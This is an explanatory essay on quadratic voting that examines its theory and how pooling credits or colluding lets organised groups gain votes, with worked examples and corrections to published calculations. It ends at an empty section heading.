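# Collusion and coordination in quadratic voting: do pooled credits let organised groups outvote disorganised ones?

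## How does quadratic voting work, and what does it assume about voters?

Quadratic voting lets a person cast several votes on one issue, at a price equal to the square of the number of votes. One vote costs 1, two votes cost 4, and ten votes cost 100. Voters pay either in money or from a budget of vote credits, which is the same size for everyone and has no use outside the vote. The economist E. Glen Weyl proposed the rule for yes-or-no decisions in 2012 and worked out much of its theory with the statistician Steven Lalley. Its supporters have since suggested it for referendums, elections, company votes and opinion surveys.

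The rising price of each extra vote makes it expensive for one determined person to buy a result. It also gives people a reason to spread votes across a group, since one person's first vote costs less than another's tenth. Critics worry that organised groups would benefit more from this than disorganised ones.

### An intense minority and an indifferent majority

Under one person, one vote, a majority that hardly cares can defeat a minority that cares strongly. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, imagine a community voting on a park. The park is worth $100 to each of 10,000 residents, and 11,000 others would each pay $2 to avoid it. The park loses by 1,000 votes, and the community misses out on a net gain of $978,000.

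Selling votes at a flat price lets people who care more buy more, but the voter who cares most then tends to decide everything. Posner and Weyl show why with two voters. Pro stands to gain $1,000 from a project and Con to lose $50. Votes cost $1 each, and both believe that an extra vote shifts the probability of winning by one percentage point. A vote is therefore worth $10 to Pro, who keeps buying, and 50 cents to Con, who buys none. Thirty people like Con would lose $1,500 in total, more than Pro would gain, and still buy no votes.

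### Why the price is a square

Quadratic voting makes each further vote dearer than the one before:

| Votes on an issue | Cost of the last vote | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 16 |
| 5 | 9 | 25 |
| 10 | 19 | 100 |

Almost everybody now buys something, because the first sliver of a vote costs next to nothing, and almost nobody buys a great deal. How much a voter buys depends on two quantities. Let *w* be what it is worth to her to get her way. Let *p* be her chance of being decisive, meaning the probability, as she sees it, that one more vote changes the result. Then:

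1. One more vote brings her an expected benefit of *p* × *w*.
2. If she already has *v* votes, one more costs her about 2*v* (the slope of *v*²).
3. She stops buying where the two are equal, at *v* = *pw*/2.

If *p* is the same for everyone, votes are proportional to *w*, so a person who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes. Landsburg's *Quadratic Voting: A Pre-Primer* (2018) checks this with whole votes. A person who values each vote at $8 buys four, since the fourth costs $7 and the fifth would cost $9, while a person who values each at $24 buys twelve. The vote totals for the two sides are therefore in the same ratio as their total stakes. In the park example, each supporter would buy fifty times as many votes as each opponent, and the park would win by about 45 to 1.

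Posner and Weyl apply the same arithmetic to Proposition 8, the measure by which California voters banned same-sex marriage in 2008. They estimate that heterosexual supporters of the ban outnumbered heterosexual opponents by about 8 percent of voters, and that LGBT voters made up about 4 percent. They assume that the outcome was worth $6,000 to each of those surplus supporters and $20,000 to each LGBT voter, and that the chance of being decisive was one in a thousand. The supporters then buy three votes each and the LGBT voters ten, so the smaller group wins by a ratio of five votes to three. Those dollar figures are guesses, and a lower one for the minority or a higher one for the majority could flip the result, but the example shows that the outcome depends on the size of each group multiplied by how strongly its members feel.

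Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, prove that no other rising price works as well as a quadratic one. They consider smooth prices that climb ever more steeply and treat votes for and against alike. They call such a price robustly optimal if the side with the larger total stake wins regardless of the number of voters, their stakes and their shared chance of being decisive. A price is robustly optimal if and only if it is quadratic (multiplying the whole price list by a constant changes nothing).

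Votes are proportional to stakes only when the cost of one more vote rises linearly, which requires a quadratic price. Suppose *v* votes cost *v* to the power *a*. A voter with stake *w* then buys votes in proportion to *w* raised to the power 1/(*a* − 1), which equals *w* only when *a* is 2. With a cubic price, votes grow with the square root of the stake, so one person with a stake of 9 would lose to four people with stakes of 2 each, whose stakes total 8. With a power of 1.5, votes grow with the square of the stake, so one person with a stake of 5 would beat the same four people. With a quadratic price, the side with the larger total stake wins in both cases.

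Lalley and Weyl also consider extreme values of the exponent *a*. As *a* falls towards 1, the price of each extra vote becomes flat and the voter with the most intense preference decides the outcome. As *a* grows without limit, everyone ends up buying exactly one vote, so the ordinary rule of one person, one vote belongs to the same family, with the steepest possible price.

The idea of pricing influence quadratically predates Weyl's work. Theodore Groves and John Ledyard suggested it in 1977 for deciding how much of a public good to supply, and Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser gave an early version of the argument above in 1980. Their schemes suited questions of amount, such as how large a budget should be, but most votes offer a choice between two options.

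### Money or credits

When quadratic voting uses money, people pay cash for votes and the organisers return the takings in equal shares. Posner and Weyl work through an example with thirty voters, ten each of three types. Each Anne gains $1,600 from a project, each Bruce loses $800 and each Carla loses $400. Majority rule rejects the project by twenty to ten. Under quadratic voting, if each extra vote has a one in a hundred chance of being decisive, each Anne buys 8 votes for $64, each Bruce 4 votes for $16 and each Carla 2 votes for $4. The project passes by 80 votes to 60. Everyone then receives $28 back, so each Bruce comes out $12 ahead on the voting and each Carla $24 ahead, which covers little of what they lose from the project.

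When voters buy votes with cash, a rich person will pay more than a poor one for the same park because a dollar matters less to the rich person, so the votes reflect wealth as well as strength of preference. Setting the price at the square of the number of votes reduces this effect (a hundred times the spending buys ten times the votes) but does not remove it. The credit version addresses the problem by giving every voter the same number of credits to divide among several referendums. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, trace it to a 2017 proposal by Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos, who wanted to use quadratic voting in public elections without letting wealth count. Lalley and Weyl also state their 2018 result in credits, which they call "voice credits".

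Suppose each voter has 100 credits for three local issues. One ballot might look like this:

| Issue | Votes | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|
| New bus line | 8 for | 64 |
| Stadium subsidy | 5 against | 25 |
| Longer library hours | 3 for | 9 |
| Total | 16 | 98 |

The voter has two credits left, too few to buy another whole vote on anything. If she had spent all her credits on the bus line, she would have had 10 votes in total instead of 16. Spreading her credits gives her more votes but less influence on the issue she cares about most.

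Votes bought with credits, unlike votes bought with cash, measure only how much a person cares about one issue compared with the others on the ballot. If a voter casts 8, 5 and 3 votes on three issues, and her chance of being decisive is the same on each, then she cares about them in that ratio. A neighbour who cares ten times as much about all three would vote the same way, because he has the same 100 credits and nothing else to spend them on.

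Lalley and Weyl assume that voters hold a large stock of credits, face many issues of which none matters very much, and can save what they do not spend, so a credit has a steady value to its owner, much as a dollar does. They also assume that society regards the initial distribution of credits as fair, and they define the best outcome as the one with the greatest total value in credits. A single ballot with credits that expire does not fit these assumptions well. Georgescu and colleagues argue that the results for the money version carry over to a fixed budget in a large electorate, since each person's payment shrinks as the electorate grows and even a small budget would then suffice. This looks doubtful, because payments shrink only when people have better uses for their money. In the model of Georgescu and colleagues, unspent credits are worth nothing, so voters have no reason to hold any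 back. The efficiency result is therefore better supported for cash, or for credits that keep their value, than for the use-or-lose budgets that people usually have in mind.

### What voters have to be like

The derivation assumes that voters agree on their chance of being decisive, act separately, and care only about the outcome and their own spending.

Quadratic voting relies on voters agreeing about the chance that a vote will be decisive, much as a market relies on shoppers facing the same price. If Anne thinks a vote is twice as likely to matter as Bruce does, she buys twice as many votes for the same stake, and the totals no longer reflect what people want. The 2018 proof assumes this agreement. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, ask whether self-interested voters would agree, and find that they would not agree exactly, though nearly all would come close.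 In their model, each voter knows her own stake and the spread of stakes in the population, and buys the number of votes that serves her best given how the others behave.

When the two sides are evenly matched in total stakes, everyone buys votes almost exactly in proportion to their stake. These purchases are small and fall with the fourth root of the number of voters, so in an electorate 10,000 times larger, each person buys a tenth as many votes.

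When one side is much stronger, its members would buy almost no votes if they expected an easy win, and a single opponent with an extreme preference could then buy enough votes to win at modest cost. In equilibrium, the stronger side buys just enough votes to make this unprofitable for all but the most extreme opponents. Those few see their chance of being decisive very differently from other voters. But in an electorate of *N* people, the probability that even one of them exists is roughly proportional to 1/*N*, and the expected loss from wrong decisions approaches zero as the electorate grows.

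Quadratic voting is less reliable in small groups. Posner and Weyl describe a committee with several moderates on one side and one extreme member on the other. The moderates assume that everybody is moderate, the extreme member knows this is wrong, and the two sides misjudge the odds of a tie in different ways. They report that in simulations, a few dozen voters are usually enough for the problem to fade.

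The assumption that voters act separately has two parts. First, Lalley and Weyl draw each voter's stake independently, so knowing what one person wants tells you nothing further about her neighbour. Second, each voter chooses her number of votes in her own interest, without exchanging promises with others. Real electorates contain unions, congregations, parties and families, whose members often want the same things and talk to one another before they vote. Weyl later criticised the independence assumption. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), a paper on voting in blockchain organisations, points out that the optimality proof also assumes one account per participant, which nobody can guarantee where accounts are anonymous and free to open.

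The remaining assumption, in the money version, is that a voter cares only about the value of the outcome to her minus what she pays. She takes no pleasure in voting for its own sake and gains nothing when a friend saves money. Landsburg adds that her payments must be small enough not to make her feel poorer, or she would value a vote differently. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, considers people who overrate their chance of being decisive and people who vote to express themselves. Using approximations rather than full proofs, he finds that both behaviours can help in a lopsided contest, because extra votes from ordinary people deter the lone extremist. In an evenly matched contest they cause some wrong decisions, though usually fewer than one-person-one-vote does.

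Quadratic voting assumes that voters act separately and that each considers only her own spending and her own stake. Pooling, in which the members of a group agree to split their spending on each issue evenly, breaks both assumptions. The members decide together how many votes each will buy, and each spends credits on issues that matter mainly to someone else in the group.

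## Why do voters with different priorities gain by pooling credits?

Suppose two friends have 100 credits each. One cares only about a new bus line and the other only about longer library hours. If each spends everything on her own issue, each issue gets 10 votes. They could instead agree to put 50 credits each into both issues. Fifty credits buy about 7.07 votes, so each issue would get about 14.14. Each friend would then have 41 percent more votes on the issue she cares about without spending more credits.

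The extra votes come from the rising price, since one friend's tenth vote for the bus line costs 19 credits and the other's first costs 1. Moving votes from the person who has many to the person who has few lowers the bill until both have the same number, and the friends can spend what they save on more votes. (If the rules allow only whole votes, each issue gets 14. Seven votes cost 49 credits, so each friend has 2 left over.)

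Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, prove that such a pair can do no better than an even split. They study Optimism, a blockchain network whose selected voters divide a pot of money among software projects that have already proved useful. In the quadratic form of the scheme, each project's score is the sum of the square roots of the amounts that voters assign to it, so it works like voting with credits. If two voters give a fixed total to one project, the sum of the square roots is largest when they contribute equally. Each voter's project then gets √2 times the votes she could have given it alone. The proof assumes that each voter cares about only one project, and that neither will let the other's project take more than half of their joint budget.

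The friends could also use pooling to save credits. If each casts 5 votes on the bus line and 5 on the library, each issue still gets its original 10 votes, but each friend uses 50 credits instead of 100.

Either friend could cheat by accepting the other's 50 credits and still spending all of hers on her own issue. The arithmetic in this section assumes that people keep their promises.

### More groups, larger gains

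Suppose that *k* people each care about a different issue. If each person splits 100 credits equally among the *k* issues, they can cast 10/√*k* votes on each one. Each issue then receives 10√*k* votes in total, compared with 10 if each person spends all their credits on their own issue. Pooling therefore multiplies the votes for each issue by √*k*.

| Number of issues pooled | Credits per person on each issue | Votes per person on each issue | Pooling gain |
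|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 50 | 7.07 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 11.1 | 3.33 | 3 |
| 25 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The same table applies if each person stands for a group, provided the groups are equal in size. Four groups double their votes by pooling, whether each has 25 people or 25,000. Recruiting more people who want the same things gives the coalition more credits and so more votes, but does not change the factor by which pooling multiplies its votes.

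Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization*, describe three voters who each have three coins, which work like credits, and who each favour a different proposal. If each voter puts all three coins on their preferred proposal, every proposal gets √3 votes (about 1.73). If each voter instead puts one coin on each proposal, every proposal gets 3 votes.

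Kovalchuk and colleagues also point out that a voter who spreads her credits as thinly as possible pays the same price for every vote. Spending *m* credits on one proposal gives her √*m* votes, while spending one credit on each of *m* proposals gives her *m* votes in total. A large enough pool can therefore undo the quadratic price. If votes must be whole, the gain is limited because each vote costs at least 1 credit. With 100 credits each, groups can get at most 10 times as many votes by pooling, and this takes a hundred groups with separate aims. The gain has no such limit if the rules allow fractions of a vote, but in either case it would be hard to find that many groups and get them to agree.

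Voters who pool credits can gain a lot without changing the overall result much. Yu and colleagues simulated 10,000 funding rounds, each with 133 voters and 374 projects, and had a pair of voters divide their credits evenly between their favourite projects. They scored the change in the projects' shares of the money on a scale where 0 means no change. The pair's scores fell between 0.013 and 0.018, and they conclude that quadratic voting strongly resists manipulation. That seems too reassuring, because the score covers all 374 projects at once, so a sizeable rise for two or three of them would hardly affect it. The simulation also has only two voters colluding, and a coalition of 50 could behave very differently.

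### A general rule

Most people care about several issues to different degrees, so examples with single-issue voters cover only an extreme case. The derivation below is original but builds on a picture from a reply in the online discussion *quadratic voting with automatic collusion*. In that picture, each voter is an arrow, and voters collude by adding their arrows and turning each one to point along the sum.

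1. A voter who casts 8 votes for the bus line and 6 for the library spends 64 + 36 = 100 credits. Draw her ballot as an arrow that runs 8 units along one axis and 6 along the other. By Pythagoras's theorem, the arrow is 10 units long. With a budget of *B* credits, everyone who spends her whole budget has an arrow of length √*B*, whatever her priorities. Votes against an issue run backwards along its axis.
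2. The group's vote totals are the sum of its members' arrows, laid end to end. If *N* arrows point in different directions, some of their length goes to waste and the sum is shorter than *N*√*B*.
3. If all the members cast the same ballot, the arrows line up and reach the full *N*√*B*. The members are free to choose the direction. To reach totals of *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, each casts one *N*th of every total, at a cost of (*T*₁² + *T*₂² + …)/*N*² credits. She can just afford this when the squares of the totals add up to *N*²*B*.

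A group that pools can therefore reach any combination of vote totals for which

*T*₁² + *T*₂² + … = *N*²*B*.

If the members vote separately, they get the sum of their individual ballots. That total matches what they could have achieved by pooling their credits only if they would all have cast the same ballot.

The pooling gain depends on how much the members' ballots differ. The overlap between two ballots is the sum of the products of their votes on each issue, divided by *B*. It is 1 for identical ballots, 0 for ballots with no issue in common, and negative for ballots that mostly oppose each other. If *r* is the average overlap over all *N*² ways of picking a first and a second member, including picking the same person twice, separate voting produces an arrow of length *N*√(*Br*), and the pooling gain is 1/√*r*. With *k* equal single-issue groups, a randomly chosen pair has the same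 issue with probability 1/*k*, so *r* is 1/*k* and the gain is √*k*, as before.

Here are four pairs of voters with 100 credits each. Each pair of numbers gives the votes on the first and second issues, and a minus sign means votes against. The pooled totals are in the same proportions as the separate totals.

| First voter | Second voter | Overlap | Total if separate | Total if pooled | Pooling gain |
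|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 0 | 10, 10 | 14.14, 14.14 | 1.41 |
| 8, 6 | 6, 8 | 0.96 | 14, 14 | 14.14, 14.14 | 1.01 |
| 8, 6 | 8, 6 | 1 | 16, 12 | 16, 12 | 1 |
| 6, 8 | 6, −8 | −0.28 | 12, 0 | 20, 0 | 1.67 |

The voters in the second row have different favourites, but they gain only 1 percent from pooling because they already support both issues. Each already casts the first few votes on both, which take the fewest credits. Single-issue voters cast those votes on the other issue only if they pool. Pooling therefore helps coalitions of people with narrow, separate aims most, and does little for people with broad, similar concerns.

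The voters in the last row agree on the first issue and disagree on the second, where their 8 votes each way cancel out. If both drop the second issue and spend all their credits on the first, they raise its total from 12 to 20 votes without changing the balance on the second.

A group whose members share a single priority gains nothing by pooling credits. A hundred commuters who care only about the bus line will cast 10 votes each without any agreement, and no other division of their credits would produce more than that total of 1,000. Talking to one another might still help them in other ways, such as working out which of several transport votes will be close. When votes are bought with money, they could also agree to spend more, but they can't do this with a fixed budget of credits.

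In a large group, the chance of picking the same person twice is negligible, so the gain depends only on how alike two random members are. If their average overlap is 0.5, the group gains about 41 percent, whether it has a thousand members or a million. To gain more from pooling, its organisers would have to bring in people who want different things.

### Unequal groups

Groups of different sizes have to decide how to share the gain. Suppose 90 people care only about the bus line and 10 only about the library, and each has 100 credits. Separately, they cast 900 votes for the bus line and 100 for the library. By the general rule, pooling lets them reach any two vote totals whose squares add to 1,000,000.

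| Arrangement | Share of all credits on the bus line | Votes for the bus line | Votes for the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| Small group takes the whole gain | 81% | 900 | 436 |
| Spending on each issue stays the same | 90% | 949 | 316 |
| Large group takes the whole gain | 99% | 995 | 100 |

In the second row, each of the 100 people gives 81 credits to the bus line and 19 to the library. Eighty-one credits buy 9 votes, so the larger group still gets 900 votes for the bus line. The library's total rises from 100 votes to 436.

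The third row shows the simplest form of pooling, in which the coalition spends the same total on each issue as before but divides it evenly among all its members. Votes for the bus line rise by 5 percent, and votes for the library more than triple. A single-issue group that makes up a fraction *f* of the coalition multiplies its votes by 1/√*f*, so the smallest groups gain the most proportionally.

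Pooling can raise the 90 bus supporters' vote total by at most 11 percent, while the 10 library supporters can more than quadruple theirs. The larger group may therefore not bother to negotiate, or may ask for something other than votes in return. It has more reason to be generous if it is already winning comfortably. If the bus line needs only 800 votes to pass, each of the 100 voters can give it 64 credits and spend the other 36 on the library, which then gets 600 votes.

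### Swaps that leave nobody worse off

Dividing votes equally can be unfair to some members. In earlier work on collusion, Weyl assumed that coalition members care about their combined benefit, so each casts the group's average number of votes on every issue. Georgescu and colleagues object that people would not join if they had to spend more credits as a result. For example, one voter might have spent 100 credits on 10 votes for the bus line, and another 4 credits on 2 votes for the library. If they cast the averages instead, each spends 26 credits on 5 votes for the bus line and 1 for the library. The first voter saves 74 credits, but the second spends 22 more.

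Georgescu and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition. A group benefits from colluding if it can redistribute its votes so that the total on every issue stays the same, no member spends more, and at least one spends less. The stricter definition matters most when members would otherwise have spent different amounts, as they often would with cash. If every member would have used up the same budget of credits, each can cast the group's average vote on every issue without exceeding that budget, so ordinary pooling also meets the stricter test, apart from rounding to whole votes.

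One way for a group to save credits is to cancel opposing votes. In one example, five members plan to cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on the same issue. The 13 votes for and 10 against leave a net total of 3. The members can produce the same total by casting 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1. Together they then spend 5 credits instead of 157, and no member spends more than planned.

The other method is to exchange votes between issues, and it works even when everyone supports all of them. A voter with more votes on one issue than on another can move one vote from the first to the second without paying more, and she pays less if the gap was at least two votes. The issues' totals stay the same if other people make moves that offset hers. Here is such an exchange among three voters:

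| Voter | Votes before (bus, library, park) | Cost before | Votes after (bus, library, park) | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 3 | 10 | 2, 0, 2 | 8 |
| B | 3, 1, 0 | 10 | 2, 2, 0 | 8 |
| C | 0, 6, 2 | 40 | 0, 5, 3 | 34 |
| Total | 4, 7, 5 | 60 | 4, 7, 5 | 50 |

A moves a vote from the park to the bus line, B moves one from the bus line to the library, and C moves one from the library to the park. The moves form a closed loop, so every issue loses one vote and gains one. Georgescu and colleagues prove that if voters' preferences contain such a loop and at least one voter in it has a gap of two votes or more, some group can collude to its members' benefit.

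A loop guarantees a gain from pooling, but voters can also gain without one. One example is two voters who cast 6, 5 and −4 votes and 10, 1 and −1 votes. Both have the same favourite issue, and no loop exists. They can still switch to 7, 4 and −3 and to 9, 2 and −2, which cuts the credits they spend from 77 to 74 and from 102 to 89. Under the general rule, a gain is possible whenever two ballots point in different directions, and these do because the second voter concentrates much more heavily on the first issue.

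Georgescu and colleagues expect suitable loops in almost all practical settings, because people's preferences never line up perfectly. They offer no data from real ballots, but the claim is plausible because any difference between two full-budget ballots leaves something to gain when votes are divisible. However, the gain may be tiny. The voter who casts 8 and 6 votes forms a loop with the one who casts 6 and 8. If each moves one vote, both cast 7 and 7, and each saves 2 credits out of 100. Few people would search for a partner and negotiate an agreement to save so little.

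These exchanges reduce the number of credits members spend without changing any vote total, so they help only if the saved credits have another use. If credits expire after the ballot, members benefit only by spending the saved credits on other votes in it. The five voters in the cancelling example would save 152 credits between them, but if the ballot contained only that issue, they could use those credits only by bidding against one another again.

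The savings from pooling are more valuable when voters can carry credits from one vote to another. In Weyl's preferred version, as Landsburg describes it, each voter receives perhaps 100 credits a year and can use them in any referendum. A group that saves credits in a spring referendum could then spend them in an autumn one.

### Outvoting people outside the agreement

Pooling can also reverse results and leave people who take no part in it worse off. Suppose four groups of 25 residents want different things: a skate park, a dog run, a night bus and a community garden. A separate set of 40 neighbours opposes each proposal. Each of the 100 supporters and 160 opponents has 100 credits and cares about only one proposal.

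| Who pools | Votes for each proposal | Votes against each proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 250 | 400 | All four fail |
| Supporters only | 500 | 400 | All four pass |
| Supporters and opponents | 500 | 800 | All four fail |

If nobody pools, each proposal loses by 250 votes to 400. If the 100 supporters pool, each casts 5 votes for every proposal, and all four pass by 500 to 400. If the 160 opponents pool as well, the votes against each proposal also double. Each proposal then loses by 500 to 800, the same ratio as without pooling, so the supporters win only when they pool and their opponents do not.

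More generally, *k* groups of equal size, each facing a separate set of opponents, can win on all their issues by pooling credits if each group is larger than 1/√*k* of its opposition. With four groups, each needs slightly more than half as many people as its opponents, and with nine, each needs slightly more than a third.

The opponents might need to organise quite widely to stop this. If the opponents of the skate park and the dog run pool their credits while the other two sets of opponents vote separately, the 80 people who pool cast about 566 votes against each of those two proposals, more than the coalition's 500. But if the coalition learns of their plan, each member can put 33 credits into each of those two proposals and 17 into each of the others. That produces about 574 votes each for the skate park and the dog run and about 412 each for the night bus and the garden, and all four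 still pass.

If three sets of opponents pool their credits, they cast about 693 votes against each proposal they oppose. The coalition can then no longer pass all four of its proposals. If the opponents keep dividing their credits evenly, it can pass at most two, and the groups whose proposals it drops have no further reason to stay.

In *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, a review of theory and experiments, Casella and Macé (2020) identify the same difficulty in vote trading generally. People with different priorities can benefit by giving up influence on minor issues for influence on major ones, but every trade also helps or harms people outside it. This applies to ordinary voting too, because groups can also trade votes under one person, one vote, as the economist Robin Hanson acknowledged in a note added to *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* on the blog Overcoming Bias.

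Whether the coalition's victory is a bad outcome depends on how much each resident cares. If all the residents care equally, each proposal helps 25 people and hurts 40, so passing all four does more harm than good. If each supporter cares twice as much as each opponent, the supporters' combined stake in a proposal is 50 against the opponents' 40, and pooling produces the better result. Under the credit version, the votes are the same in both cases, because a single-issue voter spends all 100 credits however much she cares.

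## How large must a colluding group be to change the result when votes cost money?

When votes cost money, no fixed budget caps what people spend, so a colluding group can buy more votes as well as cheaper ones. A group of *M* people who act in their joint interest buys *M* times as many votes as the same people would buy separately. Weyl concluded in 2015 that collusion is unlikely to be a severe threat in a large electorate, because any group big enough to do harm would probably be too big to hide. Some of the calculations behind that conclusion contain errors, and correcting them shows that smaller groups could do harm.

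### Cheaper votes and more votes

A group that spreads its purchases evenly across its members saves money, just as it would save credits. If the group's vote total stays the same, the result does not change, and the vote's organisers have less money to return to the electorate.

The larger effect comes from members counting one another's benefit. Suppose ten neighbours would each pay $2,000 to stop a new road, and one more vote raises the chance of stopping it by one in a thousand. An extra vote is worth $2 to each neighbour, so a neighbour acting alone buys 1 vote. That extra vote is worth $20 to the ten together, so if they agree to maximise their joint gain, each buys 10 votes.

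| | Separately | Jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Votes per neighbour | 1 | 10 |
| Votes in total | 10 | 100 |
| Total cost | $10 | $1,000 |
| Expected benefit to the ten | $200 | $2,000 |
| Net gain to the ten | $190 | $1,000 |

The same multiplication applies when members have unequal stakes. Let *U* be the total stake of the *M* members and *p* the chance of being decisive. Separately, they buy *pU*/2 votes in all. Jointly, each of them buys *pU*/2, so the group buys *M* times as many. If the voters on the other side act separately, have a total stake of *W* and see the same chance of being decisive, they buy *pW*/2 votes. The group therefore wins when

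*M* × *U* > *W*.

Weyl says that only the extra votes a group buys affect the outcome, and that cheaper votes just reduce the revenue collected. This is true if the group would buy the same number of votes either way. But a lower cost can also make it worthwhile to buy votes that no member would have bought alone, and Weyl's own analysis of one-sided contests relies on this.

### Four colluders against 200 opponents

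Goodman and Porter (2020), in *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?*, give an example in which very few colluders are enough. The example leaves out the costs of information and of voting, which they argue also favour organised interests. A proposal would cost 200 opponents $1.01 each, and would bring one proponent $100 and three others $1 each. Everyone believes that one more vote shifts the probability of winning by 1/25. The proposal's total harm is $202 and its total benefit is $103, so it ought to fail.

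| What the four proponents do | Their spending | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote separately | $4.00 | 2.06 | 4.04 |
| Split the same spending evenly | $4.00 | 4.00 | 4.04 |
| Spend ten cents more, split evenly | $4.10 | 4.05 | 4.04 |
| Maximise their joint gain | $16.97 | 8.24 | 4.04 |

Goodman and Porter say that the proposal passes if the four proponents split the $4 that the main one would have spent. They give each proponent 1 vote for $1, then add the 0.02 votes that each of the three small proponents would have bought anyway, for a total of 4.06 votes. But 0.02 votes cost about 0.04 cents for someone who has no votes yet, and about 4 cents, a hundred times as much, for someone who already has 1. If the four split the same money evenly, they get almost exactly 4 votes, and the proposal narrowly fails.

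The conclusion still holds after the correction, because ten cents more is enough to win. If the four maximise their joint gain, each counts the full $103 and buys 2.06 votes, so they win by two to one.

Goodman and Porter add that collusion gains more when members would otherwise have contributed very different amounts. This applies when the group splits a fixed sum. If the four had stakes of $25.75 each, they would already buy equal numbers of votes, so splitting their spending evenly would change nothing. They would still raise their total from 2.06 votes to 8.24 if each considered the others' benefit as well as their own when deciding how many votes to buy.

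A proponent with a $1 stake will not spend $4.24 of her own money on votes. The main proponent would therefore have to pay the other three to take part, and trust them to buy the votes once they had the money.

The opponents could defend themselves by organising too. Their number multiplied by their total stake is 200 × $202, or $40,400, compared with 4 × $103, or $412, for the proponents. The example therefore depends on four people being organised while 200 are not.

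### A secret group in a large electorate

Weyl studies a yes-or-no vote in which a single group colludes perfectly, meaning that it knows what the outcome is worth to each member and acts for their joint benefit. Everyone else votes independently, unaware of the collusion. He assumes the worst case, in which the colluders are the people who feel most strongly on one side.

The size of the group then depends on how extreme those feelings are. In his main example, based on California's Proposition 8, the number of voters with at least a given stake falls eightfold each time the stake doubles. In an electorate of ten million, the most committed voter would care roughly 215 times as much as a typical one (the cube root of ten million).

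Weyl calls his approximations heuristic, and they are less certain than Lalley and Weyl's proofs for voters who act separately. He labels results "claims" if he is at least 90 percent confident in them and "conjectures" if he is closer to 75 percent confident. All the results on collusion are claims.

When the two sides have almost equal total stakes, a group can win by voting as if its stakes were larger. Among ten million voters whose stakes are drawn independently, chance typically leaves a gap between the sides of about 3,200 times a typical stake (the square root of ten million). The five voters with the largest stakes on one side together have about 800 times a typical stake. If they collude, they vote as if they had five times that, or about 4,000, enough to overturn a typical result.

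Colluders with only typical stakes can change the result. Fifty-six such people have a combined stake of 56, which collusion multiplies by 56, to 3,136. Fifty-six people is still a tiny group in an electorate of ten million.

When one side is much stronger, its members buy just enough votes to deter nearly all lone opponents. If their lead is 100 votes, a lone opponent would have to pay $10,000 to overturn it, so only someone with a stake above $10,000 would try. Ten opponents acting together could each buy 10 votes, at a cost of $100 per person, so a stake of a little over $100 each would be enough to make them try.

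Two people may be enough if there is an upper limit on how much anyone has at stake. Only an opponent whose stake is very close to that limit would then try to overturn the favourite's lead alone. But if two people split the necessary votes equally, each pays only a quarter as much as the lone opponent would, so each needs a stake of just over a quarter of the limit. A large electorate will contain many people with stakes that high.

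For California, Weyl estimates that 3 to 7 unsuspected colluders would be enough to change the result, whether the contest was close or one-sided. He measures the damage as expected inefficiency, which is 0 percent if every decision goes the right way and 100 percent if every decision goes the wrong way. He puts it at 0.058 percent for the one-sided case without collusion. In his formula, inefficiency grows with the fifth power of the group's size, so three colluders would multiply it by 243, to about 14 percent, which is consistent with his estimate.

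Weyl admits that this is hardly better than the main earlier alternative, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. In that scheme, people report what an outcome is worth to them in dollars, the side with the larger total wins, and a person pays only if her report changed the result. Two people can cheat by both reporting enormous sums. Either report alone would have been enough, so neither changed the result and neither person pays. Weyl's case that quadratic voting is safer therefore depends on two further limits on collusion: colluders may cheat one another, and other voters may react.

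### Would members keep the deal?

In a close contest, each colluder would rather let the others pay. The ten neighbours have each agreed to buy 10 votes for $100. If one of them buys only the 1 vote she would have bought alone, she saves $99. She loses $18 in expected benefit, because each of the nine missing votes was worth $2 to her, so she gains $81 by cheating.

The gain from cheating is the square of the number of votes a member leaves unbought, so it rises quickly as a group asks more of its members. Weyl thinks this would keep collusion from doing much harm in close contests, especially if the law banned it and rewarded whistle-blowers. His 2017 proof assumes that members can resist some temptation to cheat, in proportion to what voting is worth to them. Under that assumption, the number of members a group needs to do harm grows with the fourth root of the electorate, which is 56 for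 ten million voters. The group would therefore need dozens of the most committed voters instead of about five.

Colluders may save little money by cheating, though. Suppose ten million voters have typical stakes of $10. In a near tie, one more vote would have about a 1 in 200 chance of changing the result, and a typical voter acting alone would buy a fortieth of a vote. As one of 56 colluders, she would buy 1.4 votes for about $2. Cheating would save her almost all of that, but many people would give up $2 to avoid letting down their friends. Weyl's model leaves out loyalty and shame, which are among the main things that hold real groups together.

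The friends have much less reason to cheat in a one-sided contest. If nine of the ten have bought 10 votes each against a lead of 100, the tenth friend's votes decide the result, and she will gladly pay the $100 they cost if the outcome is worth $150 to her. Her main worry is that the others might not have bought theirs, which would waste her money.

Weyl nevertheless estimates that in California a group whose members all wanted to keep the deal would need nearly 100 people in the one-sided case. He thinks a group that size would find it hard to hide, since the strongest opponents would be wealthy, opinionated and easy to identify. His estimate seems too high because it rests on a mistake about the favourite's lead. Weyl says the lead is about the square root of the stake at which a lone opponent would try to overturn it. Under his California assumptions, the lead would then grow with the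 fourth root of the electorate, but his proof uses the cube root, which is larger.

With the fourth root, a group whose members must want to keep the deal has to be about as large as one whose members simply obey. Five obedient colluders could overturn any lead that a lone opponent with 18.5 times their strongest member's stake could overturn. If each of the five buys only as many votes as she finds worthwhile, given what the others buy, the figure is 18.3. The 2017 proof gives no separate minimum for this second case and shows only that such members can do no more harm than members who obey.

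### What happens when other voters expect collusion?

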